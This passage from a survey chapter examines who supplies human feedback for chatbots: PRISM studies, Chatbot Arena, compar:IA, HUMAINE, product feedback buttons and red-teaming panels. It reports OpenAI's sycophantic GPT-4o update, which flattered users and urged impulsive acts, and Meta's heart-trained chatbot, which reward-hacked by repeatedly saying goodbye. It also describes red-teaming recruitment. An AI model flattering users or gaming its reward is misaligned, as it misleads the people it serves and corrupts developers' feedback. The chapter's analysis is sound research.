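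Participants' identities mattered less. For each topic, the researchers estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion changed the chance that someone would raise it, holding conversation type and the other characteristics constant. Of the 638 resulting coefficients, 73, or 11%, were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would have produced about six. Among the differences they found:

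- women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did;
- people aged 55 or over raised elections and travel more than 18- to 24-year-olds, and relationships and job hunting less;
- Black participants raised climate change less than white participants;
- people from almost every other region raised abortion less than Americans.

These tendencies are poor predictors of what any one person will ask. Women made up 48% of participants and wrote 59% of the messages about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, so other participants wrote the remaining 41%. On average, all the characteristics and the conversation type together explained only 3% of the variation in whether someone raised a given topic. The highest figure was 11%, for managing relationships.

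Some of the differences depend on when the study took place. It began about six weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and participants from the Middle East were especially likely to raise the conflict. Since 94% of these participants were Israeli, and many of those were Jewish, the analysis can't separate the effects of nationality, ethnicity and religion.

The researchers also looked for nearly identical messages, such as different people asking "Does God exist?" They found 273 clusters with messages from more than one person. In 84% of these, the writers were at least as mixed in age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region as a random group of the same size. Of the 14 messages in the strictest "Does God exist?" cluster, half came from religious people and half from non-religious people. Exceptions included a cluster on gun laws that came only from Americans, most of them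 white, and one on Scottish independence and Brexit from white Britons.

This is good evidence that people from different backgrounds share some questions, but the clusters held only about one message in eight. They averaged just under four messages each, and the largest ones in the strictest version of the analysis were greetings such as "Hello". Most opening messages had no close match from anyone else.

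Topic choice also varied by group in a Korean project that involved no chatbots. *Who Is Missing?* (Kwak, An and Park, 2022) analysed 2,232 two-person conversations that a government institute had recorded for language research and software. When they applied, the 2,739 speakers had to choose a topic from 15 general subjects or 13 news articles. Men tended to choose sport, and interest in family and health rose with age. Teenage boys often chose their dreams for the future, while teenage girls were more likely to choose school.

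The Korean speakers chose their topic when they applied, so the list of topics could also have affected who applied. The institute aimed to record equal numbers of men and women in each age group, but it recorded 2,064 women and 675 men. Friends and relatives who applied together were disproportionately the same age and sex. A topic that mainly interests older women would therefore appear mostly in conversations between older women.

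### How the model rankings moved

Kirk and colleagues next ranked the 21 models. They compared the scores each participant gave different replies to the same opening message, and counted scores within five points of each other as a tie. The ranking method gave more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one. They included only the 1,246 participants whose conversations they could divide equally among the three types, so that no group would look different just because it had held more controversy conversations.

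The models' rankings changed with the subject and with the participants' region. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversy conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the overall rankings, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model was seven places lower among people born in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher among those born in Africa.

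Small samples make the regional results uncertain. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, almost any of the top ten models could rank highly. PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could change the rankings in those groups considerably. The American group, with 338 people, is more reliable for comparison.

The overall ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. To compare the rankings, the researchers took the 14 models that appeared in both, drew the same number of contests for every pair, and applied the same ranking method. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while Zephyr and some other open models did better.

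The researchers suggest three possible reasons. First, visitors to Chatbot Arena brought more coding and practical tasks, whereas PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversy. Second, the participants were different people with different incentives, since PRISM paid its own. Third, PRISM told its models to reply in about 50 words, which may have handicapped models that do best when they can explain at length. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

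The subject of a conversation can affect a model's rank by prompting refusals. Replies that contained a stock refusal, such as "Sorry I cannot engage", scored about nine points lower than others of similar length and layout. A model that often refuses to discuss abortion would therefore be penalized more in PRISM than on a website where people mostly ask for help with code. But refusals, length and the other text features the researchers measured explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so most of the reasons for people's preferences remain unknown.

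### When one group chooses for everyone

A developer would most like to know how well a model trained only on, for example, men's feedback would suit women. Training many models was beyond the project's scope, so Kirk and colleagues simulated a simpler version. They drew a panel from the American participants, found the existing model with the panel's highest average score, and checked how well other Americans had scored that model. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole American sample, and with panels of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 or over. They did the same for the British sample, with similar results.

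Small panels were more likely to pick a model that other people disliked. Panels of men tended to pick worse models for the population as a whole than mixed panels did, and people who weren't men lost out. Panels of white people appeared to do slightly better than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but their choices were worse for non-white participants, a loss that can't be seen in the overall average. The researchers say that people outside the choosing group generally tended to lose out, but they cite only the panels of men and of white people as examples. They don't cite the panels of older people, so the pattern may have been weaker there.

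No model was the first choice of a majority. When the most popular model among Americans was one of the four offered, participants gave it the highest score only 45% of the time. If they had chosen among all 21 models, they would have ranked it first even less often.

A model can win most of its head-to-head comparisons and still be people's first choice less than half the time. Across the whole dataset, the strongest model, Cohere's Command, won 71% of its comparisons on average. To come first among four, it had to beat three rivals. If those results were independent, it would do so 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 36% of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a reply good enough to beat one rival will often beat the others too. So a developer who has to give everyone the same model can choose one that most people like, but many of them would still prefer another.

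### Different tastes or different questions

The losses in the simulation may arise because men and women like different answers to the same question, or because they ask different questions that suit different models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot separate the two explanations. They imagine that men ask about aliens more than women do, and that GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4, even if women who asked about aliens would have scored it just as low.

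Suppose, for example, that two groups have the same preferences on each topic and differ only in what they ask about. In both groups, 70% prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on recipes, but only 30% do on abortion, because A tends to refuse to discuss it.

| | Asks about recipes | Asks about abortion | Prefers chatbot A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 60% | 46% |

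Group 1 appears to favour A and Group 2 to favour B, although members of either group who asked the same thing would be equally likely to choose A. With two topics, the gap between the groups' rates of choosing A is the difference in how often they raise a topic multiplied by the difference in A's popularity between the topics. Here the gap is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. If the groups' topic shares had differed by only 10 points, it would have been 4 points. Since identity explained so little of topic choice in PRISM, the distortion is probably small for most broad groups. It could be much larger for a group with one dominant concern, such as Israelis during the war.

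PRISM's software assigned the models at random, so within any group, each model faced a similar mix of questions. The group's ranking is therefore a fair guide to how well the models answered the questions that group asked. Rankings from different groups are harder to compare because the groups may have asked different questions. Giving everyone equal numbers of the three conversation types helps, but an American and an Israeli can still choose different controversies.

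The best evidence that tastes differ comes from 40 cases in which two or more people sent exactly the same message and scored exactly the same reply. The highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 cases where one person scored identical replies, the average gap was only 6 points. Three people asked "Does God exist?" and received the one-word answer "yes". One scored it 71, and the other two each scored it 17. However, some of the 35-point gap may reflect people who score everything high or low, and many of these exchanges were simple greetings.

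Comparing people who raised the same topic doesn't remove self-selection either. Women who chose to discuss abortion may feel more strongly about it than women who didn't, so their scores may not represent women in general. Assigning topics at random would fix this, but many participants would then judge answers to questions they would never ask. Kirk and colleagues preferred free choice because it is closer to how people use chatbots.

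The better comparison depends on what the developer wants to know. The unadjusted scores are useful for finding out who is getting poor service, because a model that handles a group's usual questions badly is failing that group whatever the reason. They are much less useful as evidence of the group's values. A developer who trained a model to suit those supposed values might change its tone for everyone in the group, when improving its answers about aliens would have been enough.

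### The 530 people who came back

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants, who had been born in 52 countries. The new study paid £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average. The researchers describe the returning group as demographically similar to the original one, and this is true of gender, ethnicity and education. Return rates varied more by region of birth:

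| Region of birth | Took part in 2023 | Returned in 2025 | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 118 | 49 | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 114 | 39% |
| United States | 338 | 109 | 32% |
| Middle East | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| Asia | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |

The returning group was also older. The share aged 18 to 24 fell from 19.8% to 14.9%, while the share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13.1% to 18.1%. If the researchers updated participants' ages, two years of ageing could explain the fall among the youngest, but not the rise among those aged 55 to 64.

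The participants who returned to the study had been slightly lighter users of language models than the original group. In 2023, 5.3% of them used the models every day, compared with 7.3% of all 1,500 participants. By 2025, 32.3% of the returning participants were daily users. Their preferences had changed much less, and 92% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still represented what they wanted.

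The researchers used the 2023 scores to train two versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, without a reward model. The pooled version learned from everyone's preferences together. The individual version learned from the same data and from who had given each score, and it stored a short code for each participant that adjusted its replies to that person. Returning participants talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also tried the original model and one given a written description of them.

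| Version | Favourite first reply | Average score compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the improvement in scores. Individual training added about a point and a half. When participants ranked the models at the end of each conversation, the two trained versions ranked too closely to show which one participants preferred.

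One reason is that participants tended to share a preference for longer, more specific and more flattering replies, and both kinds of training made the model's replies longer and more flattering. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 57% higher odds that the participant would choose that reply. Once the researchers controlled for length, the pooled version lost much of its advantage over the original model, while the individual version kept a significant advantage.

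Letting participants choose their topics may also have hidden some of the benefit of individual training. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of reply, a pooled model can learn to give that reply to religious questions without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as in 2023, in which case the pooled model was already partly personalised. The original participants had also completed an average of only 5.3 conversations each, which left little data for learning individual preferences.

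Another limitation, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), was that the replies in the 2023 data were so alike that standard training methods struggled to learn from them whether people preferred, for example, traditional or secular values. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another multi-country dataset, cites this research for the claim that PRISM lacks diversity of values, and also criticises PRISM for relying heavily on participants from Western countries. Recruiting more widely would address the second problem, but new participants would still have had little to choose between if all four replies expressed much the same values.

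Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the same instructions, and let it choose what to discuss. It favoured subjects such as work–life balance and universal basic income, while abortion, immigration to Britain and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up almost only in the human conversations. When GPT-4o read a person's real conversations, it picked out their favourite of the four models 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, its accuracy fell to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

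## Volunteer votes in chatbot arenas and product feedback buttons

The PRISM researchers invited and paid their participants, and asked them detailed questions about themselves. Far more feedback comes from anonymous, unpaid volunteers. Some vote on public websites that compare chatbots, and others press a heart or thumbs-up button while using a product.

### How Chatbot Arena works

The best-known voting site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for either model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), visitors are unpaid and do not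 have to register, but they must accept terms that allow the site to publish their conversations.

Arena's operators use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each chatbot and a public ranking. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. It now reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, says its users' preferences have also changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much a developer could gain from the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer can therefore train a model to suit whoever visits Arena.

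People make three choices before they vote. They first decide to visit. Voting spiked when the operators added new models or updated the ranking, which suggests that many visitors follow AI news. They then decide what to ask, which sets the task for both models. Finally, they decide whether to vote. Someone who only wanted an answer has little reason to, because both models have already responded. Voting reveals the models' names, which probably appeals most to people who care which model is which.

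Many conversations end without a vote. Arena currently reports more than 700 million conversations, or between eight and nine for every vote, although the site also lets people chat without comparing models. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) note in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote.

Small differences at each step can compound. Suppose AI enthusiasts are twice as likely as other people to visit a chatbot arena, 1.5 times as likely to write a prompt once there, and 1.5 times as likely to vote after writing one. Overall, they are 4.5 times as likely to vote. If they make up 10% of the population, they will make up a third of the voters.

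### What is known about Arena's visitors

Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", which was a reasonable guess, but they had not surveyed anyone. They did know that 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and that no other language reached 2%.

The operators have also published a log of 1.8 million votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and length, some labels for its difficulty, and a scrambled identifier based on the voter's network address. The log doesn't record the voter's age, sex, education or occupation, and it has no entries for people who left without voting, so nobody can use it to work out how likely different groups are to take part.

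The identifiers show that some people vote much more than others. The 491,867 identifiers average fewer than four votes each, but in the part of the log that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% accounted for 22% of the votes. Some of these very active identifiers may represent offices or universities where many people share a connection.

More is known about the prompts. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest topic made up about 1% of the prompts. To see whether the topic affected which model won, they took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a third model judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but 53% of the time on prompts about film recommendations.

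The same model judged every contest, so differences between judges cannot explain that gap. If Arena attracts many programmers, GPT-4 will have a bigger lead there than on a site used mostly by film fans.

Chiang and colleagues also checked how carefully people voted by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge some of the same answers and look up the facts. The students agreed with the visitors 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time, which suggests that most votes are not careless. This agreement is weak evidence that the votes represent the public, because Berkeley graduate students are not typical of the public either.

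### A French arena that recruits through schools

The French government opened its own arena, compar:IA, in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers. By February 2026, more than 300,000 visitors had written 600,000 prompts and cast 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). About 89% of the prompts were in French.

The site works much like Arena, with no account and no payment. It avoids technical language. After the vote, it shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. It suggests prompts for people who can't think of one, but visitors use them for less than 6% of queries.

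The arena's designers wanted to reach the general public, but Termignon and colleagues say that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and similar institutions reinforces this. This is an informed impression, since they collect no demographic information. Science and technology or education account for 32% of the prompts, which is consistent with heavy use in education.

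The outreach also changes who selects the participants. When a teacher opens compar:IA in class, the teacher has made the decision to visit, although pupils may still choose what to ask and whether to vote. PIX, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has added the site to its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026, about five times the number of people who had visited the site by February. If many of these students vote, the ranking could change even if the models and the tastes of earlier visitors stay the same.

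Publishing the data also affects the prompts. People are often reluctant to enter confidential work that anyone may later read, and Termignon and colleagues think law, healthcare and company decisions are underrepresented as a result. A model could therefore do well on compar:IA and still be a poor choice for a French law firm. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that visitors set short test questions instead of asking for help they need, and that the site's publicity encourages questions about French language and culture.

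### HUMAINE's recruited sample

HUMAINE instead recruits a fixed number of people from each demographic group. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, who compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are worth paying for.

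The study defined 22 groups by country combined with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. One person could belong to several groups and take part once for each. Participants chose their own subject and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness. A separate AI model checked for low-effort messages, and participants had to leave after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed this way.

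| | Arena | compar:IA | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Anyone | Prolific members who fit one of 22 groups |
| Payment | None | None | £9 an hour |
| Who chooses the subject | The visitor | The visitor, with optional suggestions | The participant |
| Length of conversation | Any (1.3 turns on average by January 2024) | Any | At least 3 turns (median 6) |
| Personal details in the data | Scrambled identifier only | None | Country, age, ethnicity, politics |

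Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall ranking, weighted to match census figures, and a ranking for each group. They measured how many places each model moved, up or down, between the overall ranking and a group's ranking. The average move was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

For example, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34. Among those aged 55 or over, it came fifth and tenth, respectively. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people than younger ones, and came first among older people in both countries.

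A move of 2.8 places may reflect little real difference, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. A tiny difference in popularity, or chance, could move one of them several places. But chance should affect the results for age, ethnicity and politics, and the groups made similar numbers of comparisons. Age therefore probably matters more than ethnicity or politics, even if the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

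It is less clear that older and younger people have different tastes. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so Magistral may rank higher among young people because it answers their usual questions especially well. Petrova and colleagues did not have different age groups judge the same conversations, which would have separated the two explanations.

The older participants had all joined Prolific, so they may be more comfortable with technology than others of their generation. Petrova and colleagues also did not set quotas for sex or education.

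### Do open arenas give misleading rankings?

Petrova and colleagues argue that self-selected, anonymous users make arenas unrepresentative. Their age result supports part of that argument. But age can distort Arena's ranking only if Arena's voters also differ in age from the people the ranking is supposed to represent, and we can't check that from the public log, which contains no ages.

Comparing the rankings themselves is a more direct test. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 English-language votes by unpaid Arena visitors from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model to give everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first among the paid, stratified sample in HUMAINE, where Petrova and colleagues put the probability that it was truly the best at 95.6%.

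That agreement is more impressive because the two groups seem to have asked for different things. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help, and health was the most common subject. Petrova and colleagues also note that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of automated tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Still, agreement about the winner is weak evidence of agreement about the rest of the ranking. The next four models in HUMAINE were DeepSeek V3, Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, but Fradkin and colleagues do not report a full Arena ranking to compare them with. They also used a statistical model of voters' tastes instead of Arena's usual scoring. When researchers compared a longer list of models between PRISM and Arena, several ranked differently in the two.

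Even if the full lists differed, the difference could have several causes. HUMAINE's participants had to talk for at least three turns, which gives a model more chances to lose track of the conversation. Pay may have attracted people who would never compare chatbots for fun, and the automatic warnings may have made them more careful. To isolate the effect of who takes part, researchers would have to show the same saved answers to Arena visitors and a recruited sample under the same conditions.

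If Singh and colleagues are right, Arena's ranking would be distorted even with perfectly representative voters. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of 27 will usually be a lucky one. Arena's operators had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, mostly without announcing it, which can make scores harder to compare. Singh and several of the other researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

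On this evidence, an open arena can identify a model that most kinds of people like. It is less reliable for measuring small differences between lower-ranked models or for finding what a particular group wants. For example, a ranking based only on young Americans would have put Magistral Medium first. Individual tastes vary widely even among Arena's own voters, and Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 53% of users would be better served by a model other than the general favourite.

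### When voters become harder to please

Researchers can also use Arena's log to compare a change in who votes with a change in how people judge, which is rarely possible. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, so Chen and colleagues asked whether people would judge a model more harshly over time even if it stayed the same.

The analysis covers 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Each model was either a dated version that the developer had promised not to change or one whose files were public. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

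The rise was almost as large, at 1.57 points a month, after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, length and difficulty, so harder questions seem to explain little of it. For easy English prompts with a single reply, it was 1.30 points a month. The log does not contain the prompts themselves, so Chen and colleagues could have missed subtler changes in them.

Fussy voters could also have gradually replaced easygoing ones. To check, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month. Within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although this figure comes from only 11,642 votes and is less precise.

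This is good evidence that individual people became harsher, but it depends on each identifier belonging to one person. Identifiers are tied to network addresses, which can pass from one household to another or serve a whole office. If either happened often, a change in who was voting could also produce a rise within one identifier. The test also covers only people who kept coming back, who made up 6% of identifiers but cast 29% of the votes.

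The results for newcomers are harder to interpret. Each month, people casting their first recorded vote were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. Chen and colleagues think later arrivals had already got used to better chatbots elsewhere. But they acknowledge that each month's newcomers were different people, so later ones may simply have been harder to please. In one week of August 2024, traffic rose by more than a quarter and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped, which might mean that a new crowd had arrived, though the log cannot show who they were. Leaving that week out reduces the main trend only slightly, to 1.56 points a month.

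People's choices between two answers were steadier. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. Rising standards therefore seem to have done little harm to Arena's ranking that year. They matter more when a developer asks whether an answer is acceptable. If a new group of raters rejects more answers than a group hired a year earlier did, the developer might conclude that the new raters have different values, when the first group would by now have rejected the extra answers too.

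One way to avoid this mistake is to keep some unchanged models in the comparison. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's general rise in harshness from other models' results and subtracted it from the results of the model they were studying. This cut the average upward trend across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Feedback buttons and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Buttons inside a product reach people who did not come to compare chatbots. But pressing them is almost always optional, and people often decide whether to press based on what they thought of the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 3% of the time. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so only 57% of the clicks are positive although 80% of the answers were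 satisfactory.

The developer can still use such clicks to compare two versions of a chatbot if people's clicking habits stay the same. The comparison becomes less reliable if one version especially appeals to people who tend to click.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

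OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it added as an extra reward signal alongside changes to the model's memory and newer training data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the click data.

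Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and now calls that the wrong decision.

OpenAI doesn't say, in this account or in its shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, how many people click the buttons, how old they are, what they use ChatGPT for, or whether they like different answers from everyone else. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, even a large number of clicks could have come from a small, unusual minority. But neither account provides evidence that self-selection caused the sycophancy.

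A simpler explanation is that many people like being agreed with, at least at first. The paid participants who returned for the second PRISM study also tended to prefer more flattering replies, though they had not volunteered by pressing a button. If most users share that preference, even a perfectly representative sample would have rewarded the same behaviour. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Any user, typical or not, may enjoy a flattering reply at first and later regret the advice that came with it.

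The disagreement between users and expert testers also does not show whether people who click feedback buttons are unusual among users, because the testers were different people doing a different job. They knew OpenAI's guidelines for the model's behaviour and were looking for problems. OpenAI could test this by asking a random sample of users to judge answers that other people had already clicked on.

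### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on "Love" reactions, the hearts people can add to a Meta AI message by holding a finger on it. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often add one as they say goodbye.

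The researchers chose hearts partly because they seemed to predict whether new users would stay. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Each extra 10 percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who are fond of chatbots may give more hearts and also come back more often. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

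They then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million examples, of which 100,000 had a heart, and treated the rest as negative. This groups people who disliked an answer with people who liked it but never use hearts. If some kinds of people rarely react to messages, the reward model has few positive examples of what they enjoy.

Still, the reward model was good at its narrow task. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users had given hearts. This shows that it could predict the behaviour of people who give hearts, but not that those people represent the other users.

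Next, the researchers trained new versions of the chatbot to earn high scores for hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned Meta AI's users to one of three versions and counted the hearts:

| Weight given to hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
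| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly before the user had finished. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

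The feedback format alone can explain the goodbyes. If people mostly use hearts to end a pleasant conversation, farewells will earn hearts whether or not those people are typical. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. They added separate rewards for safety and helpfulness partly to limit such effects.

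Random assignment means the extra hearts probably came from the change in the chatbot and not from a difference between the groups. But at a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase is only 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. They could have come from many slightly happier users or a few delighted enthusiasts, and Han and colleagues do not say who gave them. Their margin of error also treats every message as independent, so it would be too small if a few users gave many of the hearts.

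### Asking users to compare two answers

A product can also ask for feedback directly. ChatGPT occasionally shows people two answers to their question and invites them to pick one. The company decides when to ask, and people may respond even if they are neither delighted nor annoyed. They can still ignore the request or choose carelessly.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones. The two answers come from different models, one of which most people are known to prefer. A user who picks at random will choose each model half the time, while an attentive user should choose the better one about as often as the general population does. They estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices and train only on data from attentive users. Formally, a user's chance of picking the better model is

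½ + attentiveness × (population's rate of picking it − ½),

where attentiveness runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care.

This could also remove careful people with unusual tastes. Suppose 70% of the population prefers model A, but a minority with different values is evenly split. A careful member of that minority would pick A half the time, so the formula would give them an attentiveness of (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5), or zero. The same could happen to someone who asks unusual questions. Cai and Li recognise this second problem and suggest clustering users or accounting for their prompts. Without such a step, the filter would have the same drawback as the agreement tests for paid raters.

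## Who joins red-teaming exercises

Red-teaming is meant to find faults, not measure average opinion, so testers don't have to mirror the population. But they need to think of looking for a fault, provoke it and recognise the result as harmful. Organisers have recruited testers through paid crowdwork, open events, invitations and applications, and these routes attract people with different strengths.

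### Crowdworkers who chose their own targets

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who did Anthropic's red-teaming task, which also supplied preference data for its reward models. All 324 workers were based in the United States, and 307 of them came from Mechanical Turk. They made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from a chatbot. The researchers offered a few example topics but let workers choose their own, and encouraged them to keep to subjects they could tolerate. After each set of five conversations, a worker could stop or take another set.

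About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. They must have averaged more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. One way to measure this concentration is to square each person's share of the work, add up the squares and divide one by the total. If the work was divided equally within each group, the result is about 77, the same as if 77 people had contributed equally. The true figure would be lower, because workers within each group made different numbers of attempts.

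Pay probably contributed to this. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set, so they could earn more per hour by working fast, and some made many near-identical attempts from a single template. Workers also varied in their skill at provoking harmful replies. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for both differences, their comparison of the models hardly changed. This supports their findings about which models were hardest to break, but the adjustment can't reveal faults that nobody looked for.

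Some gaps in the workers' data are known. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that did not appear in the workers' data. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech and violence. Self-harm and child abuse were among the rarer ones, perhaps partly because of the advice to avoid intolerable subjects.

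Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether different kinds of people found different faults, because only 115 workers answered the demographic survey, and their anonymous answers could not be matched to their attempts. The survey may also have missed many of the 50 people who made most of the attempts.

The number of faults also depends on who judges them. Three reviewers read each conversation in the sample and often disagreed with one another and with the original worker about whether the attempt had succeeded. When the question was reduced to yes or no, their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

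### Testers with assigned targets

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave testers much less discretion. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recruited 313 people. Of these, 225 red-teamed a chatbot and 286 judged conversations, so about 200 did both. The researchers paid them for their time, which removed the incentive to rush.

Software generated the instructions for each conversation, choosing at random which safety rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The tester still picked the topic.

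The researchers tested whether people are better at red-teaming on behalf of their own group by assigning half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

Matching affected how people judged the results. When the rule was about hate speech, members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken it in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could explain. The size of the overall gap is unclear because Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' figure for both rules together as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither is consistent with 41% for each rule separately.

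Group members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel made up only of outsiders could therefore have provoked the same replies but counted fewer of them as hate speech.

Assigning topics did not remove the effects of recruitment. The researchers could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted, so their coverage of those groups was less even.

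### A queue at a hacker conference

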